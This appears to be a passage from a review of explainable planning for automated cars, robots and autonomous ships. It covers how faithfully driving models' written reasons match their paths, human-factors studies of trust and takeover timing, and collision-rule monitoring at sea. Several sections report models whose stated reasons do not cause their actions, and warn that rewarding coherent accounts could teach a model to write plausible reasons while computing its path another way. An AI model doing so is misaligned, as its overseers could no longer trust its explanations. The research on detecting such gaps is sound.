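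The published figures make leakage plausible. If the scoring layer relied only on what the concept names mean, labels with a precision of 23% should make the driving worse, yet it hardly changed. Another possible explanation is that many labelling errors affect all 146 candidates about equally and so do not change which one is chosen. Engineers could test for leakage by rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 and measuring how much worse the driving gets. A large decline would mean that the decimals had been carrying information that no driver could read.

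A concept can correctly explain a planner's decision without explaining why the network inferred that concept. CW-Net showed that the planner stopped for a stopped vehicle that did not exist, but not why the earlier layers had inferred one. Tomov attributes the mistake to the planner's past training data. To confirm that, engineers would have to test the earlier layers like any other opaque network.

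### What people came to believe about the car

The study's main claim is about people's mental models, meaning their ideas of how the car behaves and when it will fail. In the preprint's online experiment, 120 people rated how far they agreed with a wrong explanation of the car's behaviour. Seeing the concepts made people less willing to accept it, with an average rating of 3.37 compared with 5.46 in the control group.

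The *Nature* version has different experiments, which The Rundown describes as one online study with nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and another that analysed 99 participants after attention checks. The larger study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, which is a fairer comparison than no information. People who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events. But a person was driving the car in this study's public-road recordings, so the study did not test anyone supervising the planner in traffic.

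None of these experiments measured crashes or successful interventions. Better predictions by people watching a screen at home could lead to earlier braking on the road, but the display could also make a driver look away from the road at the wrong moment. The researchers say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display would have to avoid distracting them. They describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a few scenarios with one type of planner. For now it is better suited to engineers and trained safety drivers on a track, who can run another test when a reading looks suspicious.

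### Driving models that write sentences

A planner that explains itself with a list of concepts can give only the reasons its designers put on the list. Sentences are more flexible, and developers have been adding them to driving models for several years. In 2023, the British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, which commented on driving but did not control the car. LINGO-2, introduced in 2024, generated both the commentary and the car's path. Researchers who test whether such commentary is true now usually study NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which anyone can download.

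Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model. Its language model, Cosmos-Reason, takes in recent camera images and writes one sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." A second network, the trajectory decoder, has access to this sentence and the image features. It then refines random noise step by step into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) calls these sentences a Chain of Causation and describes how people and software labelled driving recordings with them. The model first learns to imitate these examples, and then reinforcement learning rewards good reasoning and agreement between the sentence and the path.

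If x is everything the model receives from the cameras and the car's recent movement, c the sentence and τ the path, the model produces them in this order:

c from p(c | x), then τ from p(τ | c, x)

The main difficulty is the x in the second step, because it lets the decoder take what it needs directly from the images and ignore the sentence. The path would look the same either way. In CW-Net's main design, by contrast, the scoring layer cannot bypass the concepts. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) defines strict faithfulness so that if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right regardless of the images.

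Strict faithfulness would be risky on a road, however, because a car that planned its path only from its written explanation could hit a pedestrian the explanation left out. Letting the planner also use the camera images directly makes the car safer when the explanation is wrong, but the explanation is then less faithful because the path can depend on things it doesn't mention.

Other models connect text and movement differently. AutoVLA writes its reasoning, followed by a series of action tokens that each stand for a short piece of movement. ORION answers questions about the scene and compresses the result into a single planning token, a list of numbers from which another network generates the path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, and that some developers therefore move the reasoning into the network's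 hidden states, which lets the car respond faster but leaves no text to check.

### What happens when researchers change the words

The most direct test is to replace the sentence, keep the images the same and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. Any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, so they also gave each model a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

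Δ = (shift in the path after the edit) − (shift after the paraphrase)

The table gives the average shift along the path in metres. For scale, the last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
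| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Removing their text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did. Rewriting ORION's decision so that it called for the opposite manoeuvre moved the path no more than a harmless paraphrase did. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to each kind of changed meaning. Deleting its sentence made almost no difference, though, so the images alone seem to lead the decoder to much the same path.

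Manalu and colleagues call this coupling weak because even the largest effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is a little harsh, since rewriting "nudge left" as "nudge right" should move a car by only a metre or two, so an average of 0.64 m could be a substantial response. The measure also records only how far the path moved, not whether it moved in the direction the new sentence described.

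*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from Uber's autonomous-vehicle research group, also measured the direction of the text's effect. On an empty simulated road, the researchers replaced Alpamayo-1.5's text with a sentence about a car or a pedestrian ahead. The distance the model predicted it would travel over the next two seconds fell by 0.39 m and 0.35 m respectively. A sentence calling for acceleration increased it by 0.08 m. These small changes added up when the model drove. After 5.9 seconds with the false sentence about a car, it had travelled 20 m less than normal. On another route, the model got stuck in all four attempts while its text described speed bumps and animals that were not there. When the researchers inserted a sentence telling it to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

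This is strong evidence that Alpamayo-1.5's words can influence its driving, and it shows that this influence can do harm. If the car stops because its text mentions an animal that isn't there, the explanation is faithful but the decision is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads, because Alpamayo had learned from real camera images and the simulator's graphics were unfamiliar to it. They also found that the text had less influence when the scene contained something conspicuous.

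ORION failed the same test. Text affected its planned path regardless of what the text meant. One of its own texts made it plan a shorter path at 82% of time steps, by 0.44 m on average. Randomly shuffling the words had nearly the same effect, at 81% and 0.43 m. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 m, almost twice as much as the original text.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) got a different result for Alpamayo-1.5. They inserted reasons that called for conflicting actions, and the model's path did not change. They tested only one scene, so the result shows that the model can ignore its text but not how often it does. The three findings are consistent if the text matters mostly when the images are ambiguous. That would be a problem for an explanation, because readers cannot tell from the text how far the images had already determined the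 path.

### When words and movement agree

A simpler test compares what a model writes with what it then does. Manalu and colleagues took every scene where a model wrote that it would go left or right, and checked which side its path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
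| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

By this measure, Alpamayo's own sentence predicts its direction no better than chance. The method may explain part of this result. Alpamayo often writes about nudging slightly to one side, and on a road that bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up to the right of where it started. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) warn about this problem with raw coordinates in *Drive the Thoughts*. They took the road into account in their own comparison and found a much better match for Alpamayo-1.5.

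AutoVLA's high score is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model receives a driving instruction that could produce both its words and its path. An instruction to turn left, for example, could produce a sentence about turning left and a path that turns left, with no link between the two. The editing experiment supports this explanation, since AutoVLA's path hardly changed when the researchers negated its stated decision. Similarly, ORION had the best agreement between stated intentions and speed of the three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, but the order of its words made no difference. Agreement between words and movement is therefore poor evidence that the words caused the movement.

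Manalu and colleagues also edited the images. They erased the object that a model had named as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new text never described the erased object as still present, so the text does respond to what is in the scene. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same.

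A model may also describe a scene well without identifying what matters in it. Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions about real scenes to test whether models can distinguish objects that affect the car now, such as a green light, from those that might soon affect it, such as a pedestrian beside a crosswalk, and those that have no effect, such as a van parked out of the way. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing, while a general model related to its language component reached 71%. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, so some of the gap may be due to formatting. Across 13 models, the correlation between the share of correct answers and the error in the predicted path was −0.1. That is too few models to rule out a moderate relationship, but there is no sign that models that answer such questions well also drive well.

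### Using the sentence to check the path

A sentence that did not cause the path can still be useful as a check on it. Yu and colleagues propose a runtime monitor that raises an alarm when the path does not carry out the stated manoeuvre. To see whether this could work, they collected 150 sentences and paths from Alpamayo-1.5 in scenes reconstructed from real drives and judged each by hand.

A third of the sentences were unreliable. Most of these described something that was not there, such as a vehicle "ahead" that was actually in the next lane, and a few proposed something dangerous, such as overtaking into oncoming traffic. Sentences about keeping to the lane were much more reliable (61 of 75 were sound) than those about changing lanes (16 of 42).

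The table covers the 100 reliable sentences.

| Path | Safe | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the sentence | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| Inconsistent with the sentence | 19 | 7 | 27% |

A perfect consistency check would have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths, far better than chance, but it would also have rejected 19 safe ones. Real checks are less accurate. Yu and colleagues asked four language models to compare each sentence with its path, and scored them with F₁, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The models scored 0.56 to 0.62 with raw coordinates, and 0.65 to 0.82 when they also received the path's position relative to the lane.

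Yu and colleagues' check would pass a path that faithfully follows a sentence about overtaking into oncoming traffic. People removed the 50 unreliable sentences before the comparison, but a car on the road would have nobody to do that. The researchers also chose scenes for variety, and one person labelled most of them, so the percentages do not measure how often Alpamayo would go wrong in ordinary traffic. The monitor might work best beside one that checks distances to other vehicles, since that check does not depend on the sentence.

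### Training a model to mean what it writes

Developers could try to improve the sentences during training. Foutter and colleagues, several of them at Stanford University and NVIDIA, first asked whether current training already does this. They distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which only has to improve the driving. They used 200 samples to compare an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved while the sentences stayed the same or got worse, so rewarding good driving evidently does not guarantee good reasons.

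They then trained a separate network, Pinocchio, to judge five links in the chain from the images to the path. For instance, it checks whether the scene description fits the images, whether the justification follows from the description, and whether the path carries out the decision. A planner trained with these judgements as rewards scored 4% higher on faithfulness than one trained with the usual consistency reward, and 18% higher than one trained only to reduce errors in its path. It was also 1.6 times as responsive to edited images of rare situations, such as an obstacle that appears or disappears.

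The response to edited images is the more convincing result because it tests whether the model reacts to a cause, while the faithfulness scores measure only whether the parts of the account fit together. Foutter and colleagues prove that a strictly faithful model would pass all five checks, but they point out that a model can pass without being strictly faithful. A model could learn to write perfectly coherent accounts while computing its path in some other way, and a reward for coherence might encourage that.

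### Explanations in terms of driving rules

Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, avoid free text altogether. Their planner reports how strongly each of six rules bears on the current path. The rules cover collisions, lane boundaries, the speed limit, what the car can physically do, comfort and progress along the route. Each has a cost Jᵢ that rises as the path X breaks the rule, and the explanation is based on the size of the gradient:

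gᵢ = √(‖∇Jᵢ(X)‖² / D)

D is the number of values that describe the path. When gᵢ is large, a small change to the path would considerably reduce the cost of rule i. The researchers call gᵢ "rule pressure". Calculating it exactly takes 63 milliseconds, so they trained a small network to estimate it in 8 milliseconds, which adds no noticeable delay to a planner that needs about 250 milliseconds per step.

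The rules influenced the planner during training, because Ye and colleagues added penalties based on them to the usual goal of imitating human drivers. On the hardest set of simulated scenarios, the planner's score for avoiding collisions rose from 87 to 92 out of 100, although it made slightly less progress. The separate explanation network estimates the pressure on a path that the planner has already produced and cannot change that path.

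The estimates were moderately good, with the network picking the same dominant rule as the exact calculation in about 71% of cases. Rule pressure also tended to rise before the matching kind of trouble, but the average correlation was only about 0.2. A display of rule pressure would therefore give an engineer some idea of where to look in a recording, but it would be a poor basis for an alarm.

Another, more basic problem with using pressure as a reason is that it describes what is still wrong with a path better than why the planner chose it. When a path comfortably satisfies a rule, the rule's cost and gradient are both close to zero. Suppose the planner swings wide around a cyclist to avoid a collision. Because the finished path leaves plenty of room, its collision pressure is low, and the display might show comfort or progress as the dominant rule instead. Ye and colleagues leave tests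 that intervene on the supposed cause to future work.

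## Whether explanations help drivers and robot operators

An explanation can accurately describe why a planner chose an action and still not help the person who receives it, who may misread it, ignore it or get it too late. Testing whether explanations help requires experiments with people, and many of these experiments measure something other than safety.

### Four outcomes and calibrated trust

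Researchers judge explanations by four kinds of outcome, and a good result on one can accompany a dangerous result on the road.

| Outcome | What researchers record | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Preferences and satisfaction | People may like a message that distracts them |
| Trust | Ratings of how willing people are to rely on the system | People may trust a system that is about to fail |
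| Correct prediction | Guesses about what the system will do next | People may foresee a failure too late to act |
| Safe intervention | Takeovers when needed, and none when not | A simulator may count a late takeover as a success |

Higher trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability justifies. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour, such as adopting a wrong output, rather than a feeling. People can over-rely on a system they do not trust much, for instance to save time or effort.

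Suppose a driver supervises a car that plans 90 good manoeuvres and 10 bad ones. Without explanations, the driver accepts 75 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones. With explanations, those numbers rise to 85 and 8. The number of correct decisions rises from 80 to 87, and the driver would probably report more trust in a questionnaire. But the driver now accepts 80% of the bad manoeuvres instead of 50%, which would not be visible in an experiment that reports only overall accuracy.

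*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. It also cites one study in which explanations increased over-reliance and another in which they reduced it, so the effect seems to depend on the task and the explanation. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) describes a home healthcare robot that contradicted a person's memory. Participants tended to side with the robot, most often reasoning that the person had forgotten or overlooked something. They over-trusted the robot whether it communicated with low or high transparency.

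One remedy for over-reliance is to give users reasons why the system might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance more than supporting explanations did. It proposes showing these reasons only when a user's trust is high, because showing them all the time could make people reject good advice too. This may suit someone reading a recommendation at a desk, but a driver has little time to compare two explanations of the same obstacle.

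### "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

An early driving experiment shows that how much drivers like an explanation can differ widely from how safely they drive with it. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested 64 students on a 12-kilometre course in a simulator at Stanford University. The students drove the car themselves, but it braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. Three groups heard a voice alert, which came about a second apart from the braking. One group heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third heard both in one sentence. A fourth group heard no alert.

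Students who heard only a "how" message, such as "Car is braking", ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. This difference is large, about 1.3 standard deviations. Koo and colleagues suggest that the "how" message made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. Yet the students who heard both messages reported the worst feelings. Hearing a reason raised acceptance of the car by about 0.6 standard deviations.

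The safety result is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured six aspects of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count differed significantly. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time on a single measure, but a standard correction for six measures raises that to about 6%. The automatic braking also responded to real hazards, so students never had to overrule it. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about how messages affect attention, but it did not test whether they help a driver catch a car's mistake.

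### What passengers think of explanations

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested explanations shown on a mixed-reality display to passengers riding in vehicles on real roads. They compared showing what the car had perceived, where its attention lay, or both, either constantly or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved ratings of usability, trust, safety and awareness without adding mental effort, even when the display gave no causes. They also found that an estimate of traffic risk could be used to decide when to show an explanation, which was particularly useful when passengers felt overwhelmed.

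These ratings are more believable than ratings of a video because the passengers rode in real traffic. But the passengers had no driving task, so the findings apply much more to the comfort of robotaxi passengers than to drivers who must supervise a car.

University of Michigan researchers found that explanations increased trust only when an autonomous car gave them before it acted, according to DBusiness' *Report Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*.

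Wrong explanations can reduce people's confidence in a car even when it drives well. Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people online videos of a simulated car that always drove properly. Each person saw the same scenes with three kinds of explanation: one that was correct, one that gave the right action but the wrong reason, and one that got both wrong. In one scene, the car said it was braking for a cyclist when a pedestrian was crossing.

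| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The share of answers in which people preferred relying on the car to taking control fell from about 37% to 16%. The participants, whose average age was 24, were responding to an imagined situation. Seeing three versions of each scene probably also made the errors easier to notice.

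Passengers would be right to lose confidence if the planner really had mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist, but not if separate software had written the explanation without affecting the driving, because the car would be no less safe than before. A fluent explanation could also make poor driving look better, but the experiment could not show this because the car never drove badly.

### Failures without a warning

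Drivers who supervise a car face a harder problem when the car misses a hazard, because it won't warn them. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers through six such failures each in a moving simulator. One group had no display. The other groups saw the view ahead overlaid with boxes around the objects the car had detected, its planned path, or both. During a failure, the box around a pedestrian might be missing, or the planned path might run through the pedestrian.

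Showing the planned path raised trust by 15.5 points, and showing the path and the boxes together raised it by 20.8, on a scale where answers ranged from 0 to 91. The boxes alone did not raise trust significantly, but they raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.6 points on a scale where the highest answer was 7. Drivers who saw both displays reported less awareness than those who saw only the boxes, perhaps because the view was more cluttered.

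The rise in trust is a little worrying because drivers gave these ratings after the car had failed, when calibrated trust should have been low with any display. The ratings may instead show that drivers valued a display that let them see the failure coming.

None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues found an indirect effect, in which the displays raised awareness and more aware drivers took over more often. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, and those who had just avoided a crash may have remembered being more alert than they were. Each display was also tested with only 12 drivers, which the researchers calculate gave them a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Conditions outside the car had a clearer effect. Drivers had about 1.1 seconds more to spare when the hazard was visible from the start, and about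 0.6 seconds less at night.

The success rate of about 85% is probably also too high. The simulator paused as soon as a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10%, and skipped the rest of the event. On average, drivers had 1.1 seconds left. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² must start braking about 0.9 seconds before it would reach the obstacle to stop in time, so some of the later responses counted as successes could have ended in a collision.

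Drivers also take over without being told to. *What were they thinking?*, from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, reports a 2026 simulator study there by Yinsu Zhang, Ranjana Mehta and Tony McDonald. Drivers who chose to take control reported lower trust, looked more at the control for switching off the automation, and had less activity in four brain regions. The researchers could not predict drivers' decisions from gaze and brain data. The study did not test explanations, and it did not establish whether lower trust caused takeovers or the reverse. If distrust leads people to take over, an explanation that raises trust could discourage necessary takeovers as well as needless ones.

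### The seconds a message takes

An explanation can help in an emergency only if the driver takes it in and responds while the car still has room to stop. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, the seven words "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" take 2.8 seconds to say. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the research literature, defined as the time from a takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The table applies these figures to a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

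| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing the seven-word message | 2.8 s | 56 m |
| Taking over | 2.7 s | 54 m |
| Braking at 8 m/s² | 2.5 s | 25 m |
| Total | 8.0 s | 135 m |

This is a cautious estimate, because a driver can start to respond before the voice has finished. But a driver who responds to "Car is braking" has not yet heard the reason.

In the earlier braking example, the obstacle first comes into view 60 m away. That is too close for the average driver, who would need 79 m to stop even if the warning were a simple tone instead of a sentence. Drivers in real cars run by four manufacturers reacted faster, averaging 1.14 seconds, possibly because many were trained testers who expected trouble. They could stop within 48 m of a tone. Waiting to hear just "Obstacle ahead" would add 16 m, for a total of 64 m, which is 4 m too far.

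There is more time for an explanation when a car can foresee that it will need help, for example before roadworks. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare suggest giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds, and many experiments use seven. A car at 20 m/s travels 140 m in seven seconds, barely more than the total in the table. Some drivers also take much longer than average to respond. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.3 seconds to begin steering or braking, with a standard deviation of 1.8 seconds, so some would need about eight seconds.

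When a warning comes very early, drivers may mistake the request to take over for a false alarm. An explanation might help most in this case, because a driver who hears that roadworks begin in 300 m has less reason to dismiss the request. Operators ashore who supervise a slow ship may have even more warning.

### Robots that admit their mistakes

People usually have time to listen to an explanation when a robot arm has stopped, but experiments with robots have also concentrated on ratings. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a real robot arm that was made to fail by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. Afterwards, the robot carried on without comment, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the mistake and apologised.

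People rated their trust in the robot and its intelligence higher when it acknowledged the failure, especially after gripping and placement mistakes. Ratings improved even when the robot vaguely admitted failure without giving a cause, so the ratings are weak evidence that people understood what went wrong. When the robot named a gripping or placement mistake, it also corrected the mistake, so it is hard to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the repair.

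Tabatabaei and colleagues chose failures that could not hurt anyone. The vague message also invited people to make any necessary fixes themselves. This is harmless with a puzzle, but it could lead a worker to reach close to an industrial arm that is about to move again. A test of safe intervention would record whether people chose the right repair and waited until the arm was safe to approach.

Other studies also found that people like robots to explain themselves. In *REX* (2024), an online study, explanations that gave the robot's reasons for a problem and its repair scored higher on trust and satisfaction than those that named only the type of problem. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) found that people rated a robot as more intelligent and trustworthy if it explained problems before it failed rather than afterwards. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), 63.9% of participants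 preferred a spoken account when a robot failed while fetching medical items. These ratings may matter for whether workers accept a robot, but a worker can be satisfied with an explanation and still choose the wrong repair.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) comes closer to measuring reliance. Participants choose whether to let a robot deliver medicines by itself or steer it remotely, while they also have medicines to count. The robot succeeds 75% of the time on its own. After a failure, it gives a short explanation, a long one, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The success rate stays at 75% whatever the message, so an apology may persuade people to delegate more without making the robot more dependable. How much each person should rely on the robot would depend on how well they steer and how much the counting matters.

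### Shorter, rarer and later explanations

Designers have responded to the time limit partly by shortening messages and choosing how to deliver them. *Investigating effects of multimodal explanations* (2023) found that spoken explanations generally gave the best takeover performance, followed by text or symbols on the instrument cluster, while ambient light had little or no effect. Manhua Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a simulator study of 39 drivers. They preferred more information, but the extra information may have slowed their response to hazards.

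Another approach is to explain only what the driver does not already know. *Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a car track the driver's gaze and explain its braking if the driver has not seen the pedestrian ahead. If the driver has seen the pedestrian, the explanation would only add to their mental load. The car would also explain behaviour that contradicts the driver's expectations, giving experienced drivers a brief cue and novices a fuller account.

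Rakotonirainy and colleagues note that a driver may clearly see a mattress on a motorway without understanding why the car reacts as it does. They propose a framework drawn partly from the commentary of 37 experienced drivers, but have not yet tested it on people riding in an automated car. The framework also works only for hazards that the car has detected. In the failures that Wang and colleagues staged, the car would not have detected the pedestrian, so it could not have explained the hazard to the driver.

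A message that fails as a live warning can still be useful for training or debugging. An engineer who replays a recording usually knows that something went wrong and can look for the message that matters. A driver has to notice that message as it appears, and may have stopped reading after a hundred correct ones. The engineer can also check a suspicious message by running the scene again, as the testers of the Concept-Wrapper Network could on their private track.

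Ordinary drivers could get some of the same benefit from an explanation after the event. Once the car has parked, they have time to learn that it braked for a shadow, or that it failed to detect a cyclist and a backup system stopped it. The aim is to correct the driver's mental model before the next trip, and sometimes that should lower trust, so the Michigan finding that late explanations do little to increase trust is not a strong objection. The Wisconsin researchers plan to test a related idea, giving drivers information that could change their trust before they drive.

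## Monitoring and explaining collision avoidance at sea

The officer of a slow-turning ship often has several minutes to take in an explanation, compared with a few seconds for a driver supervising a car. The ship's supervisor may also be on land, in a remote operations centre. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes operators whose work ranges from passive monitoring to direct control of the ship. These operators depend on a data link, so what they see may be late or incomplete.

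The international collision regulations of 1972 (COLREGs) leave a lot to judgement. They require a ship to act in "ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", as quoted in Maritime SA's *Conduct of Vessels in Any Condition of Visibility*. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) points out that the 41 rules lack measurable quantities for deciding whether a manoeuvre complied. Anyone who builds a monitor therefore has to choose the numbers it uses to judge compliance.

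### A crossing encounter

Suppose own ship, the one under supervision, steers north at 12 knots, or 12 nautical miles (22 km) per hour. Another vessel is 3 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north, and steers west at 12 knots. The two are 5 miles apart. After t hours, the other vessel's position relative to own ship is

x = 3 − 12t (miles east), y = 4 − 12t (miles north)

The first equation contains the other vessel's movement and the second contains own ship's. The distance D between them follows from

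D² = (3 − 12t)² + (4 − 12t)²

D is smallest when the rate of change of D² is zero, which gives 7 − 24t = 0, so t = 7/24 of an hour, or 17.5 minutes. At that moment x = −0.5 and y = 0.5, so D = √0.5, or about 0.7 nautical miles (1.3 km). Navigators call this the closest point of approach.

The 1.3 km gap depends on the other vessel keeping its speed. If that vessel slowed to 9 knots now, it would take 20 minutes to cover the 3 miles to own ship's track. Own ship, 4 miles from the same point, would arrive at the same time, and they would collide.

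The other vessel is 37° to starboard (right) of own ship's bow. *Multiple Ships Cooperative Navigation and Collision Avoidance using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) summarises the crossing rule as requiring the vessel that has the other on its starboard side to give way. Own ship must therefore take early and substantial action. The other vessel should keep its course and speed, but may act if necessary to prevent a collision.

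This duty applies only if there is a risk of collision. Under the regulations, a risk is presumed when the compass bearing of an approaching vessel does not change appreciably. Here the bearing moves from 37° to 34° in the first five minutes. Few navigators would consider that change large enough to rule out a risk, so a cautious monitor would classify own ship as the give-way vessel from the start.

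The table compares five possible actions, assuming that own ship changes course or speed instantly. A real ship would take longer, especially to slow down.

| Own ship's action | Closest approach (nautical miles) | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | 0.7 | Little room if the other vessel slows |
| Turn 10° to starboard | 1.1 | The other crew may not notice the turn |
| Turn 30° to starboard | 2.0 | A short detour |
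| Turn 30° to port | 0.6 | Crosses ahead of the other vessel |
| Halve the speed | 2.2 | Takes effect slowly and is hard to see |

The 10° turn might satisfy a rule about distance, but Rule 8, as quoted in *Aeolus Ocean* (2023), requires changes large enough to be "readily apparent" to the other vessel. Rule 15 requires the give-way vessel to avoid crossing ahead if it can, which counts against the turn to port. The 30° turn to starboard is therefore the obvious choice. If own ship delays that turn by five minutes, the closest approach falls from 2.0 to 1.6 miles, and a ten-minute delay reduces it to 1.2 miles.

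### What a monitor checks in this encounter

If the designers set a minimum passing distance of 1 mile, the predicted margin is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 miles, and the monitor can raise an alarm more than 17 minutes before the closest approach. The monitor has to repeat the calculation throughout the encounter because the other vessel may change its speed.

The monitor also has to check the sensors that supply the calculation. It can compare the radar track with the position, course and speed that the other vessel broadcasts by radio. An error of 5° in the other vessel's course would put the closest approach anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 miles, so a radar that is working normally can still be too imprecise to show whether the ships will pass safely.

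To check compliance with the rules, the monitor needs to confirm that own ship has identified its role correctly and plans an early, obvious turn to the right side. After the turn, the monitor should check that the predicted passing distance has increased.

The link to shore needs its own check. The ships approach each other at about 17 knots, so a five-second delay puts the other vessel about 44 m out of place on the operator's screen. That makes little difference in open water but could matter a great deal beside a quay. A frozen picture is more dangerous, because after five minutes without an update the screen would still show a distance of 5 miles when the real distance was 3.6. The display therefore needs to show the age of its data, and the monitor needs to raise an alarm when updates stop.

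Alarms should also stay on record after they clear. Porathe's *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* discusses the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost power off Norway in 2019 after warning alarms had come on and cleared by themselves. An operator ashore who looks only at current alarms could miss such a pattern.

### What the operator needs to know

*Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a collision avoidance system show the person supervising it what it has perceived, how it reasoned, what it decided and what it plans to do. In a crossing encounter, a message might read: "A vessel 5 miles off the starboard bow will pass within 0.7 miles in 17 minutes. This is a crossing situation, and we must give way. We are turning 30° to starboard to pass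 2.0 miles away. A port turn would cross its bow at 0.6 miles."

The operator can check the first sentence against the radar and the second against the rules, and use the chart to see whether the turn leads into shallow water. The last sentence explains why the ship did not do something else, which is what an experienced officer is most likely to ask. Reading the message aloud takes about 16 seconds, during which own ship travels roughly 100 m of the 3.5 miles it will cover before the closest approach.

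### Explanations from the planner's own costs

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a system that produces this kind of comparison. Their planner tries out a set of course and speed changes, predicts the path τ that each would produce, and adds up seven costs:

φ(τ) = f₁(τ) + f₂(τ) + … + f₇(τ)

The costs account for factors such as collision risk, compliance with the regulations, and deviation from the planned course and speed. The planner chooses the path with the lowest total cost and recalculates every five seconds. The software also simulates the encounter in advance, so the supervisor gets the explanation before the ship starts to turn.

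To explain a choice, the software compares the chosen path with the original route and with one alternative, such as the port turn with the lowest total penalty, and finds the penalty on which the chosen path has the largest advantage. Suppose the chosen starboard turn has penalties of 1 for collision risk, 0 for rule compliance and 2 for changing course, while the port turn has 6, 3 and 2. The differences are −5, −3 and 0, so the software gives collision risk as the explanation. It shows the supervisor this risk as a passing distance, because a penalty of 1 or 6 would mean nothing to a navigator.

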